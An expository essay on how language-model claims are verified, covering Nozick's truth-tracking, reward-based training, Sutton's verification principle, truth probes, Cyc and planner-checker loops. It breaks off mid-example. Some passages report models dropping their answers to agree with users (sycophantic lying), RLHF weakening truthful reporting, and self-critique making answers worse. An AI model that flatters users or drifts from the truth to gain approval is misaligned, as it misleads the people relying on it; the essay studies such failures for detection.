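# Learned and Rule-Based Fact Verification for Language Models

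## What truth-tracking means and how claims are checked

Fact verification for language models means checking whether what a model has written is true. A language model is a neural network that learns from a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, divide chatbot training into two stages. In pretraining, the network learns to continue text from websites, books and articles. In posttraining, developers adjust it using sample conversations and human rankings of its answers.

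Neither stage guarantees that a sentence the model writes later will be true. Lopez-Paz (2026) argues in *Against All Likelihood* that likelihood is neither necessary nor sufficient for truth. Improbable things happen every day, such as somebody winning the lottery. A falsehood that appears often enough in the training text becomes probable but is still false, so fluency is weak evidence of correctness.

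Some researchers have tried to look inside the model instead of checking its claims against outside evidence. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested two methods that train a small classifier, or probe, on the network's internal states to identify statements the model represents as true. Both failed to generalise in very basic ways. This result is old and covers only two early methods, but even a perfect probe would only reveal what the model represents as true, and those statements could still be false.

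### One claim, two checks

Suppose a student is reading Nozick's *Knowledge and Scepticism* (1988), a chapter in an Oxford anthology on perceptual knowledge. The student asks a language model when the text first came out, and the model answers "1988".

A program can check the answer by searching a library catalogue for the title and comparing the year in the record with the year in the claim. A programmer wrote every step of this procedure before the claim existed. If the record gives the anthology's date, the years match and the program accepts the claim.

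The other way is to search, choosing each step based on what the previous one turned up. The checker may start with the same record, but that record is for an anthology, and anthologies often reprint older work, so the checker opens the chapter next. According to a note at the foot of its first page, the text is abridged from Robert Nozick's book *Philosophical Explanations*, copyright 1981. The checker then finds the argument in that book and rejects the claim.

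This example doesn't show that search is better than lookup. The lookup would have returned the right answer with far less work if the catalogue had a field for the original date, and the search would have made the same error as the lookup if it had stopped at the title page. Both methods take a claim and return a verdict on whether it is correct, and any procedure that does this is a *verifier*.

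### Tracking the truth

A verifier can be right by accident. *The Analysis of Knowledge*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, quotes Bertrand Russell's example of a stopped clock. Someone who looks at the clock when it happens to show the right time gains a true belief about the time but, Russell held, not knowledge. If the clock had stopped at one o'clock, someone who looked at one would be right, but the clock would still have shown one at ten past.

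Nozick made this kind of complaint into a definition. A person's true belief that *p* tracks the truth when two further conditions hold, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy names variance and adherence:

- *Variance*: if *p* were false, the person would not believe *p*.
- *Adherence*: if *p* were true, the person would believe *p*.

Roughly, both conditions concern what the person would believe in the situations closest to the actual one, not in every logically possible situation. For variance, these are the closest situations in which *p* is false, and for adherence, the closest in which *p* is true. For a verifier, "accept" can replace "believe", which avoids the question of whether a program has beliefs. A verifier tracks the truth of a claim if it would reject the claim were it false and accept it were it true.

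The stopped clock fails variance. It passes adherence trivially, since a clock stuck at one o'clock shows one o'clock whenever it is one o'clock. A program that accepts everything also passes adherence, and a program that rejects everything passes variance, so neither condition is worth much alone. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates a failure of adherence with Jones, who believes that it is Friday whenever Johnson wears a green shirt. If Johnson wears red one Friday, Jones won't believe that it is Friday. The catalogue lookup fails variance, as the clock does, because it would accept "1988" for any chapter in the volume, new or reprinted. If this chapter had been new, the verdict would have been correct but no better founded.

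*Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds, 2026) makes the same point with the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead." The sentence may come from a calibrated assay whose logs and reference standards would expose an error, or from a text-only model that produced it because such numbers fit the genre. Its wording and truth conditions are the same either way. Reynolds uses "truth-tracking" more loosely than Nozick did, to mean the patterned support that makes correct results likely to survive further checks. Truth-tracking in this sense is a matter of degree, which suits real verifiers better than a yes-or-no definition.

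Most epistemologists no longer treat variance as a requirement on *knowledge*. In the standard objection, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, George knows that he has hands. But by the variance condition he cannot know that he is not the handless victim of a deceiving demon, because if he were, he would still believe that he was not. Many philosophers find it intolerable that George could know the first but not the second. They prefer *safety*, which requires that *p* be true in all nearby situations where the person believes *p*. Wolff (1998), in *Philosophical Explanations*, an encyclopedia entry named after Nozick's book, notes another odd result of Nozick's account, which is that one can know "*p* and *q*" without knowing *q*.

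For verifiers, these consequences look less like defects. A catalogue check may track the claim "the book dates from 1981 and nobody has tampered with the catalogue", because the most likely way for that claim to be false is that the book has a different date, which the check would catch. It does not track "nobody has tampered with the catalogue", because a tampered catalogue could return the same record. That seems right, since the check provides evidence about the book but very little about whether the catalogue is reliable.

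Truth-tracking has a separate meaning in formal learning theory, the mathematical study of which inference methods are bound to reach the right answer. Baltag, Gierasimczuk and Smets, in *Truth-Tracking by Belief Revision*, understand successful learning as convergence to true beliefs. Lin (2024), in *Convergence to the Truth*, describes convergentism, a tradition that judges methods by their ability to reach the truth across a range of possible scenarios. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) gives the example of an ornithologist who sees one black raven, concludes that all ravens are black, and drops the conclusion only if a raven of another colour turns up. This ornithologist ends on the right answer whatever colours the observed ravens are, whereas a colleague who refuses to generalise never answers the question if every raven is black.

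But the bold ornithologist may be wrong today, and can't tell when the conjecture has become final. Nozick's conditions apply to a single verdict, whereas convergence is a property of a method over an unlimited run of evidence. Such convergence is usually called *identification in the limit*, so "truth-tracking" can be reserved for Nozick's sense.

### Errors and the standard behind them

Two terms from logic describe a verifier's behavior across all the claims it might check. Let *T* be the set of true claims and *A* the set of claims the verifier accepts.

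- *Soundness*: *A* ⊆ *T*. The verifier never accepts a false claim.
- *Completeness*: *T* ⊆ *A*. The verifier accepts every true claim.

A false claim that the verifier accepts is a *false positive*, and a true claim that it rejects is a *false negative*. A verifier that rejects everything is sound, even though it also rejects every true claim. Similarly, *TruthfulQA* (2021), a benchmark that measures how truthful a model's answers are, counts an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model that replies "No comment" to every question gets a perfect score for truthfulness. The benchmark therefore also scores how informative the answers are.

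How likely an accepted claim is to be true depends on the share of false claims in the input as well as on the verifier. For example, a verifier might accept 10% of false claims and 95% of true ones. If 100 of 1,000 claims are false, it accepts 10 false and 855 true claims, so about one acceptance in 87 is wrong. If 900 of the 1,000 are false, the same verifier accepts 90 false and 95 true claims, so nearly half of its acceptances are wrong.

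A tester has to choose the set *T*. The answers the tester treats as correct when scoring a verifier or a model are called the *ground truth*. *TruthfulQA* uses literal truth about the real world as its standard, so it counts claims that hold only within a belief system as false, such as the astrological claim that Libras are friendly. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, a write-up of experiments on how models reason about open questions, describes a hypothetical chatbot from 1543, trained on church text, whose user asks whether Copernicus is right. A verifier with the same church text as its ground truth would reject heliocentrism and show no error by its own standard, because soundness and completeness are always relative to the chosen ground truth.

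A low error count on a test set does not establish tracking either. Millière and Buckner warn that models can be right for the wrong reasons, because the test items may have appeared in the training text or a surface pattern may happen to go with the correct answer. One remedy is to change the fact and see whether the verdict changes with it. Lopez-Paz, drawing partly on Nozick's later work, suggests the complementary idea of judging a statement's truth by its invariance across relevant changes of environment. Together, these ideas give a workable test in which changing the year in a claim should flip the verdict, but rewording the claim should not.

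### Fixed or learned, one-shot or interactive

Verifiers differ in whether they are learned and in whether they are interactive. A *fixed procedure* follows steps that somebody wrote in advance and that experience does not change, while a *learned verifier* gets its behaviour from training on examples, labels or rewards. A *one-shot* verifier makes a single pass and returns a verdict, while an *interactive* one can use a result to choose what to look at next. The search for Nozick's date was interactive, unlike the lookup, but it did not require learning. A programmer could have written the rule "if the record is an anthology, open the first page of the chapter and look for the word 'abridged' or 'reprinted'".

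| | One-shot | Interactive |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed** | Symbolic answer checker: reduces "0.5" and "1/2" to the same form and compares them | Scripted multi-step search: follows written if-then rules from record to page to source |
| **Learned** | Trained classifier: reads a claim and a passage and estimates whether the passage supports the claim | Trained search agent: chooses each query, each page and the moment to stop by a policy that training has shaped |

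Methods in opposite corners of the table differ in two ways, so comparing them doesn't show which difference affected the result. If a trained search agent beats a one-query lookup, either its training or its additional evidence could explain the gap. To isolate the effect of learning, the agent should be compared with a scripted search that uses the same tools.

Reynolds distinguishes between the constraint a model inherits from its training text and live correction by a current record, sensor or test. Once training stops, changes in the world cannot alter the model's weights, so they can affect a verdict only through material that arrives at the time of the check. A simple database lookup may therefore reflect a change that an elaborate classifier working from memory would miss.

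Most working systems combine learned and rule-based parts. A catalogue query needs a title and a year, which a trained model often extracts from a free-form sentence. A trained search agent usually works under a page limit that a programmer set. The best judge in *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* puts a language model inside a hand-designed debate format. After calibration on three human-labelled examples, its scores correlated at 0.595 with human annotation on hard conceptual questions. That is respectable for such material, but the paper leaves open whether the agreement would hold once a model is under pressure to score well.

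### Training by reward

*Reinforcement learning* trains a system by scoring its actions with a number (the reward) and adjusting its weights so that actions with higher rewards become more likely. It requires a way to score actions, but not examples of correct ones. For a language model, an action is usually a whole answer. The model writes several answers to a question, the scoring rule rates each one, and the update makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores come from human preferences, typically through a second model trained to predict them.

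The choice of reward can directly affect tracking. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) used Cramér's V to measure how closely a model's explicit claims followed the facts it had just seen, which were positive, negative or unknown. Cramér's V runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. It fell from 0.575 before RLHF to 0.269 after, a drop of 0.306 (95% confidence interval 0.278 to 0.334). The paper attributes the drop to weaker commitment to reporting the truth, because separate multiple-choice questions did not show a similar increase in the model's confusion about the facts. Cramér's V is a reasonable statistical proxy for Nozick's conditionals, though it measures only an average association.

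*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) takes the score from an automatic check instead. In mathematics, a program compares the model's final answer with an answer key, and in programming, it runs the model's code against a set of tests. An answer that passes earns the reward. Forecasts can be scored automatically too, once the outcome is known. The model states a probability *q*, the outcome *o* is 1 or 0, and the reward falls as the Brier score (*q* − *o*)² rises. The model does best on average by stating the probability its evidence supports. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* reports that training on this reward improved forecasting more than imitating examples did. It also reports that training on one aspect of truth-seeking often left performance on another unchanged or made it worse.

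### What a verdict rests on

A fixed procedure's verdict is only as reliable as its rules, its records, and the step that turns an ordinary sentence into a query. A learned verifier's verdict depends on the labels or rewards used to train it and on whether the new claim is similar enough to those in training. Both are much harder to inspect than a fixed procedure's rules, which people can read. If the learned verifier is interactive, its verdict also depends heavily on where it searched and why it stopped.

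The dispute is over whether learning can supply this reliability by itself or always depends on a fixed standard. In each of the following cases, the standard remains but has moved to another part of the system. RLVR relies on an answer key, and a classifier relies on labels. Baltag and colleagues showed that some ways of revising beliefs can learn everything learnable, but their result requires, among other things, that the observations contain all the true data and nothing false.

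But standards themselves change over time. Reynolds describes how people have revised thermometer readings, calibration standards, fever thresholds and estimates of normal body temperature in light of one another, without permanently treating any one of them as the standard for the rest. If this pattern is general, a fixed standard is one that people learned earlier and then stopped revising. For any class of claims, we can then ask what must already be right before the verifier checks its first claim for its acceptances to be reliable, and how much of that experience could have established.

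## Whether knowledge requires the ability to check it

If people have to keep revising a verifier's standards, their work grows with the amount of knowledge it covers. Richard Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning, used this point to argue in 2001 that a machine with a large body of knowledge has to keep that knowledge correct itself, because people can't.

### The verification principle

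In *Verification, The Key to AI*, Sutton (2001) concludes that an AI system can build up and keep knowledge "only to the extent that it can verify that knowledge itself".

1. Machine knowledge contains errors, and separate entries interact in ways nobody foresaw, so somebody or something has to keep correcting it.
2. People can do this only for as much knowledge as they can monitor and understand.
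3. Beyond that size, the system must make the corrections.
4. A system can correct only what it can check.

Sutton cites the history of chess programs as evidence that people can maintain only so much. Many early programs contained hand-written advice on which moves to make in different kinds of position. As programmers added rules, the rules interfered with one another, and the programs needed constant repair. Programs that searched through possible moves eventually overtook them. Sutton's motto is "Never program anything bigger than your head". In an untitled note written a day earlier, Sutton (2001) made a similar complaint about CYC, Doug Lenat's project to write down general knowledge as database entries. The people entering the knowledge had to use the same categories and mean the same things by them, and there always seemed to be more cases that didn't fit than did.

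The limit is less strict than the motto suggests. Maintaining a large store of knowledge by hand takes a lot of work, but many people can do it together. Wikipedia, launched in the same year, long ago became too large for any one person to keep track of, and people still do much of the correcting.

The principle is also broader than the argument supports. The argument shows that a system needs its own checks once it has more knowledge than its keepers can manage, but the principle covers all knowledge, including a small catalogue that two librarians keep in perfect order. The note of 14 November has a more defensible, conditional version: if the designers don't want the job of keeping the system's knowledge correct, the system has to do it.

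Sutton did not think this would be easy. The sentence "there is a book on the table" is short, but to verify it, a robot would need to know, among much else, what it should see and feel as it picks the book up. Sutton thought even a small part of that would be very complex to express. His other example is the claim that the lunchroom can be reached by going down a floor. Testing it takes routines for finding the stairs, descending them and recognising the lunchroom, and for coping with a closed stairway or a person coming the other way. Adding an unverified entry takes almost no effort by comparison, which may be why database builders kept doing it.

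A robot can act in the world and still not learn from its mistakes. It may label something a doorway, fail to get through it, and go on labelling similar things as doorways, because nothing connects the failure to the label. Sutton proposes attaching a test to the labelling routine. A robot that can try to sit on an object and measure whether it succeeded can correct its own detector of things to sit on, whereas a detector that only responds to the sight of chairs depends on people to say which objects were chairs.

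The robot in this example would still be maintaining its own knowledge if learning changed only its detector and a designer wrote the test once, say as a pressure threshold and a time limit.

### Holding a check without learning it

Sutton's treatment of games supports the same conclusion. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, satisfied the principle when it chose a move, because it could find a good one without being told, by searching the positions that could follow and scoring them. But it couldn't search to the end of the game, so it scored positions with a function that people had tuned and that it never assessed. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program, assessed and improved its own scoring function. Both programs relied on people for the rules of their game. A system can therefore verify its knowledge at one level while depending on people at the level below.

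The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* (2026) reports a later talk in which he applied the idea to discovery. Discovery, he said, takes variation (producing different options), evaluation (testing them) and selective retention (keeping what works). He said ordinary generative models produce many variants but have no way to evaluate them, so the good ones are lost. His examples of evaluation include checkmating an opponent, a proof that passes a formal check, a program that runs as it should, and a high score in a simulator. He credits AlphaProof, which proves theorems, and Claude Code, which writes programs, with true discovery.

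Sutton's principle requires a system to contain its own check and run it without help, but the system need not have learned that check. A fixed procedure can therefore satisfy the principle, such as applying the rules of chess to identify checkmate or using rules written by programmers to decide whether a formal proof is valid. A learned verifier does not satisfy it if people must keep supplying fresh labels.

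His best-known essay, *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), seems to favour learning more strongly. It argues that AI researchers have repeatedly built human knowledge of a domain into their systems, and that general methods which improve with more computation have repeatedly outperformed those systems. But the general methods he names are search and learning, and a search needs a way to recognise a solution. A proof checker can recognise a valid proof without containing any advice on how to find one. The lesson therefore counts much more against a verifier full of hand-written facts than against a small set of rules that a search can apply millions of times.

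Sutton also claims less for the lesson than many who cite it do. In the 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the lesson is an empirical observation about some 70 years of history and need not hold for the next 70. He said that starting from human knowledge doesn't have to be bad, but in practice it always has been. He speculated that researchers get locked into the human-knowledge approach for psychological reasons.

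### The big world hypothesis

Sutton also needs the premise that the world is too large for anyone to write enough checks in advance if he is to conclude that a system must *learn* its checks. He comes close to supplying it in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 interview with him and his former student. Their *big world hypothesis* holds that the world is massively more complex than any agent in it, partly because it contains other agents, and two equally complex systems can't fully model each other. Every agent therefore has to use severe approximations and keep adjusting them to the part of the world it is in.

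The 2001 essay already gave everyday examples, such as whether Leslie will be in her office if Sutton takes a bagel there, and how long the drive to work will take. A programmer can list the consequences of every legal chess move, but not of these actions. Mathematics is like chess in this respect, because people know what each operation does. Sutton cites Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, as an example.

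Javed gave a practical version of the argument when the interviewers raised self-driving cars, which some companies train mainly in simulation. A simulator built by hand stays wrong until engineers notice that it differs too much from the road and fix it. If the agent had learned the simulator from its own experience, it could correct the error by continuing to learn.

This is a good argument for learning in cases where people are slow to notice errors, but it does not make learned checks reliable. If every agent's approximations are severe, so are a learned verifier's, and it will accept some false claims. Learning helps the verifier recover from the errors it can detect.

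The size of the world also matters more for some claims than for others. One short procedure checks every sum a model might write, but nobody can write down today how to test a claim about what a particular client will want next week.

Claims about the past fit awkwardly into Sutton's scheme for a different reason. He told Patel that knowledge consists of statements about an agent's stream of experience, which the agent can test against that stream. "Nozick's argument first appeared in 1981" is not about anyone's future experience, and the nearest testable substitute is a prediction that whoever opens the chapter will find a note with that date. This prediction could come true even if the note were wrong, so an agent limited to such tests depends on accurate records to be right about the past.

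### Ground truth in text

The big world hypothesis implies that a language model with fixed weights will go out of date. Sutton went further in the Patel interview and denied that such a model has anything to be right about: "There's no ground truth." He argued that prior knowledge is a first guess at the truth, so there must be a way to check it later. In reinforcement learning, the reward provides that check, and an agent that predicts the world can compare its predictions with what happens. A language model's set-up gives it no way to check whether what it said was the right thing to say.

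Patel objected that next-token prediction already does this, because the model guesses and then adjusts. Sutton replied that the next token is what the model should say, not what the world does in response. He added that a surprising reply from a user does not change the model.

Both have a point. During pretraining, each guess does meet a right answer, namely the token the author wrote, so there is a standard. But it's a standard for what people write, and people write falsehoods. The disagreement then turns on whether a network can do well by that standard without distinguishing true statements from false ones. (By the 2026 talk, The Decoder notes, Sutton was aiming only at models that don't evaluate their output as they run. He allowed that models with search, tools or verifiers can form part of a discovery system, which exempts many current products.)

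Levinstein and Herrmann are sceptical of the probes they tested, but they think a network trained only to predict tokens may well predict better if it keeps track of what is true. Similarly, an investor who cares only about returns still needs accurate beliefs about companies.

### A one-layer model of truth

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) shows how this could happen. It starts from the *truth co-occurrence hypothesis*, which holds that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. For example, a page containing the claim that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most to also contain the claim that the Earth is flat, so a network that detects the first falsehood can better predict the second.

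They tested the idea on artificial data. Each training example *x y x′ y′* contains two subjects, each followed by an attribute, such as "the capital of France", "Paris", "Churchill's nationality", "British". Every subject *x* has one correct attribute *g*(*x*). With probability ρ, a hidden bit *T* is 1 and the example is truthful, meaning both attributes are correct. Otherwise *T* is 0 and both attributes are drawn at random from the set *A* of all attributes.

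A network that has memorised *g* but ignores *T* should give the correct second attribute the probability ρ + (1 − ρ)/|*A*|, whatever came before. A network that infers *T* from the first pair can be confident after a true pair and spread its bets after a false one. When *A* is very large, this lowers the average loss on the second attribute by

*H*(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ).

The saving shrinks as falsehoods become rarer, from one bit at ρ = 0.5 to about 0.08 bits at ρ = 0.99, but training still rewards it.

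The network in the toy model has a single attention layer, which averages information from the tokens so far. When it reads *x*, it adds a vector for the attribute it expects, *g*(*x*), and subtracts one for *x* itself. When it reads *y*, it adds a vector for the subject that *y* belongs to and subtracts one for *y*. With *e* for subject vectors and *u* for attribute vectors, the total is

−*a*₁*e*(*x*) + *a*₂*e*(*g*⁻¹(*y*)) + *b*₁*u*(*g*(*x*)) − *b*₂*u*(*y*),

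where all four coefficients are positive. If *y* is correct, then *g*(*x*) = *y* and *g*⁻¹(*y*) = *x*, so the terms partly cancel. The squared length of the total is then smaller than for a false pair by 2*a*₁*a*₂ + 2*b*₁*b*₂.

Layer normalisation then rescales every vector to the same length. After a true pair, less is left over from *x* and *y*, so the prediction for *x′* takes up a larger share of the rescaled vector and is sharper. Normalisation also makes the truth signal *linear*, meaning a flat boundary can separate the states for true pairs from those for false ones. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that no such boundary exists in the toy model without normalisation.

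They then trained all the parameters of a one-layer network, with 512 subjects, 512 attributes and ρ = 0.99, and learning went through two phases. Within about 1,000 batches the network had memorised the facts, and it predicted the correct second attribute with near certainty even after a false pair. The linear truth signal appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, and at roughly the same time the network became less confident after false pairs. In this network, the signal never developed when every training example was true.

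Evidence that real text works this way is weaker. Ravfogel and colleagues used 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled how certain each reported event was. About 2.1% of the events with definite labels were "certain-false", and two events from the same article were both certain-false about twice as often as expected by chance. But such labels record whether the text presents an event as having happened. "The strike did not take place" can be a true sentence about a certain-false event, so the clustering of these events is little evidence that falsehoods cluster.

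Their test on Llama-3-8B, a language model from Meta, is more convincing. The model gave the correct ending of a factual statement about 4.5 times as much probability after true sentences as after false ones. Shifting the model's internal states in the direction from their average on false sentences to their average on true ones tended to raise the probability of the correct ending, even after false sentences.

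This answers part of Sutton's claim, since predicting text can reward a network for separating true from false without labels. In the toy model, however, "true" means the attribute that usually follows the subject in training. If most of the training text dated Nozick's argument to 1988, the network would classify the correct date as false. The signal therefore fails Nozick's variance condition wherever the text repeats an error, and someone or something still has to correct the error. The objection defeats Sutton's flat denial of ground truth but not his conditional argument about upkeep.

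### Reading the signal with a probe

If large models carry a truth signal, a probe that reads it could check claims without an outside source. Levinstein and Herrmann showed that it is hard to know whether a probe has found one. Their probes were small neural networks trained on LLaMA 30b's internal states for labelled sentences about animals, cities, companies and other topics. They tested each probe on a topic it had not seen, and accuracy ranged from 69% to 97%. Then they negated some of the sentences, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy on the scientific facts changed as follows.

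| Test sentences and training data | Last layer | Fourth from last | Eighth from last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative facts; probe trained on other affirmative topics | 82.6% | 82.1% | 81.0% |
| Negated facts; same training | 40.8% | 37.3% | 37.3% |
| Negated facts; training adds the affirmative facts and negated company sentences | 52.6% | 56.8% | 60.1% |

About half of the negated sentences were true, so guessing would score around 50%. The original probes scored lower, as though they were still responding to the sentence without its "not".

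The other method they tested, contrast-consistent search, needs no labels. It takes a sentence and its negation and trains the probe to give them probabilities that add up to 1 and lie far apart. Its accuracy was between 50% and 57%, where 50% is the minimum possible. In two of the three layers, the probe had learned to detect negation. In the last layer, it gave affirmative sentences an average probability of 0.968 and negated ones 0.035, although only about half of each were true.

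Levinstein and Herrmann doubt that better training would fully solve this. Coherence cannot single out truth, because the probabilities that a sentence is "true and commonly believed" and that it is "false or not commonly believed" also add up to 1. Labels are limited too, because people can label only the sentences whose truth they already know, and most of those are also commonly believed or easy to look up. A probe that had learned one of these properties instead of truth would pass the same tests.

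Later work has explained much of the trouble with negation. *Truth is Universal* (2024) attributed most of the linear truth signal to two directions, one that tracks truth whatever the form of the sentence and one that flips when the sentence contains a "not". *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) followed these directions through the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It scored probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the probe ranks every false statement above every true one.

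A probe trained on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" was nearly perfect on such sentences from layer 4 onward. On the negated versions, it scored close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, then generalised well in the middle layers. At layer 7, the direction that flips under negation accounted for about 0.38 of the truth-related variance, and the general direction accounted for about 0.1. The two were level at layer 12, which *Truth is Universal* had examined, and by the middle layers the general direction was dominant.

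Depth can't be the whole explanation, because Levinstein and Herrmann had probed the last layers of their model. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that success depends more on the language model than on the probe, and its experiments use Llama models of increasing ability. Poulis and colleagues describe its results as showing strong generalisation across simple logical changes and weaker generalisation to harder question-answering sets. However, it set a low bar for success on a negated topic, counting any AUROC above 0.5.

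Probes are less reliable when the model must work something out. To judge "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five names, the model must recall several facts and count. Poulis and colleagues found that the truth signal for such statements, as for arithmetic, emerges only in late layers, and that probes generalise much less well when a statement requires a few of these steps. Telling the model to assess correctness changed the direction of the signal and sometimes improved transfer between factual recall tasks. Levinstein and Herrmann had suggested this kind of experiment in 2023.

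Rewording a statement should not change the verdict on whether it is true, but the evidence is discouraging. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tested three probing methods on four model families as statements became less like pretraining text, and its subtitle attributes the probes' success to superficial resemblance. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) looked for an "honesty direction" in models trained on wrong answers. The direction scored at least 0.9997 on the original questions, but between 0.52 and 0.59 on paraphrases of held-out questions in every model. This is only indirect evidence about truth probes, because the direction concerns a trained habit of answering wrongly rather than the truth of statements. Each test also used only 106 questions.

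Results also conflict on whether probes transfer between subjects. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that linear probes generally failed on new tasks, but transferred better when they relied on overlapping features. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that models have both general and specialised truth directions, and that a probe trained on one subject picks up a mixture of them. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, probes transferred well among definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical truths. They failed almost entirely, with an AUROC of about 0.55, on *sycophantic lying*, in which the model drops its original answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the domains did well on each of them, so a general direction exists.

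It is less clear that the model uses this direction. Levinstein and Herrmann, following the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, hold that a pattern represents truth for a model only if the model relies on it in its task. Ying and colleagues found that pushing the model's internal states along the general direction made its answers slightly worse, while pushing them along specialised directions helped. The successful intervention on Llama-3-8B fits this finding, because it used a specialised direction, taken only from facts about which language a person speaks.

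Posttraining can also move the signal. Probes trained on other kinds of truth detected sycophantic lying with an AUROC of 0.74 in the pretrained versions of two Llama models, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Ying and colleagues conclude that reliable detection needs labelled examples of sycophantic lying itself. They could make such examples because they had recorded the model's answers before and after the user stated a preference. A probe returns a score even when it no longer works, so people have to notice a new kind of falsehood before they can label it. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Sutton asks of any store of knowledge, "what keeps the knowledge in it correct?", and for these probes the answer is still the people who write the labels.

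## What a fixed procedure guarantees

A fixed procedure needs no labelled examples. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) argue for writing knowledge down as explicit rules instead, citing Cyc, the project Sutton had criticised. By 2023, Cyc's staff had spent about 2,000 person-years writing tens of millions of rules and facts by hand.

One example asks whether a person who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling. The program starts with a description of the situation and some general rules: a daughter is one of a person's children, people love their children, a first step is a significant accomplishment, a significant accomplishment by someone you love makes you happy, and happy people smile. To test the answer that the person is smiling, the program adds the statement that the person is not smiling, then combines statements until it reaches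 a contradiction. If the description and the rules are true, the added statement must be false, so the person is smiling.

Cyc records every step and the source of each rule, so anyone who doubts the answer can look for the weak premise. Lenat and Marcus call the result an argument and not a proof, because the logic is sound but a premise such as "people love their children" is only usually true. If a chain used five such rules, each independently true in 95% of cases, all five would hold in only 77% of cases. The record also helps only people who can see it, and *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) describes a lukewarm reception for Cyc outside the company that owns it, possibly because the system is closed.

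Another advantage is repeatability. Lenat and Marcus cite a 2023 study in which chatbots' answers about whether a number was prime changed from one month to the next. A program that tries every divisor up to the number's square root gives the same answer every time. Any errors it makes also don't depend on the contents of a training text.

### A model proposes and a checker decides

Language models can depend heavily on familiar wording. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) shows this with Blocks World, a standard planning puzzle in which the task is to find the moves that turn one arrangement of blocks into another. GPT-4, then a leading model, solved 34.3% of 600 problems after seeing one example, but only 4.3% when the actions and objects had misleading names. The renaming makes no difference to conventional planning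 programs, which use only the logical structure of the problem.

Their proposal, LLM-Modulo, uses the model as a source of ideas and leaves the decision to an external checker.

1. The model reads the problem and writes a candidate plan.
2. A translation step, which a language model can do, puts the plan into the checker's notation.
3. The checker goes through the plan action by action. It confirms that each action is possible in the current state, works out the resulting state, and finally confirms that the last state meets the goal.
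4. If the plan passes, the system returns it. Otherwise, the list of faults goes into the next prompt and the model tries again.

The system can return only plans that the model proposes and the checker accepts. If the checker is sound, it accepts only correct plans, so every returned plan is correct no matter how many wrong plans the model proposes. But the system can't return a correct plan that the model never proposes, so its completeness depends on the model.

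The experiments fit this analysis. Within 15 rounds, the loop solved 82% of the Blocks World problems, but only about 10% of those with misleading names. The few plans it returned for the renamed problems had all passed the same check.

In graph colouring, where linked points must have different colours, letting GPT-4 criticise its own solutions gave worse results than taking its first answer. It failed to recognise correct colourings and replaced them with wrong ones.

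These scores date from 2024 or earlier, so they are weak evidence of what later models can do unaided. Later that year, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) tested o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, in a similar loop. o1 appeared to be a better generator than ordinary language models and to gain more from the checker's feedback. The argument about *G* and *A* still applies to stronger models, because a better model makes the system more complete while the checker still ensures that it is sound.

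The guarantee holds only relative to a description of the world that specifies which actions exist, what they require and what they change. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest having a language model help draft this description and a human expert correct it. If both overlook a crane's weight limit, the checker will accept a plan that exceeds it.

### Proof kernels

The strongest guarantee comes from a proof assistant, a program for writing mathematics in a formal language and checking it. In Lean, for example, a user might state that the sum of two even numbers is even:

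∀*a* ∀*b* (Even(*a*) ∧ Even(*b*) → Even(*a* + *b*)).

A person, a search program or a language model then supplies a proof. Since *a* and *b* are even, *a* = 2*j* and *b* = 2*k* for some whole numbers *j* and *k*, so *a* + *b* = 2(*j* + *k*), which is even. Lean expands this proof into elementary steps. A small program called the kernel uses a fixed list of rules to check that each step follows from axioms, definitions or earlier results, and rejects the proof if any step does not.

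With this design, people need to trust only the small kernel. The software that finds the proof can be large, unreliable or learned, because the kernel checks what it produces. If the kernel has no bugs and accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms. A rejected proof fails, but the statement may still be true and have another proof.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, adds that the kernel does not certify that the formal statement expresses the intended problem. Translating an ordinary sentence into a formal one is a separate source of error.

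### Answer checkers and the case of 1/2

Most answers to mathematics problems come without a formal proof, so a symbolic answer checker checks only the final result. Suppose a problem asks for the probability that a fair coin lands heads, the answer key gives "1/2", and the model writes "The answer is 0.5."

1. The checker extracts the answer, "0.5", from the sentence, leaving out the full stop.
2. It parses both strings as numbers, reading "0.5" as 5/10 and "1/2" as 1/2.
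3. It subtracts one from the other. Since 5/10 − 1/2 = 0, it accepts the answer.

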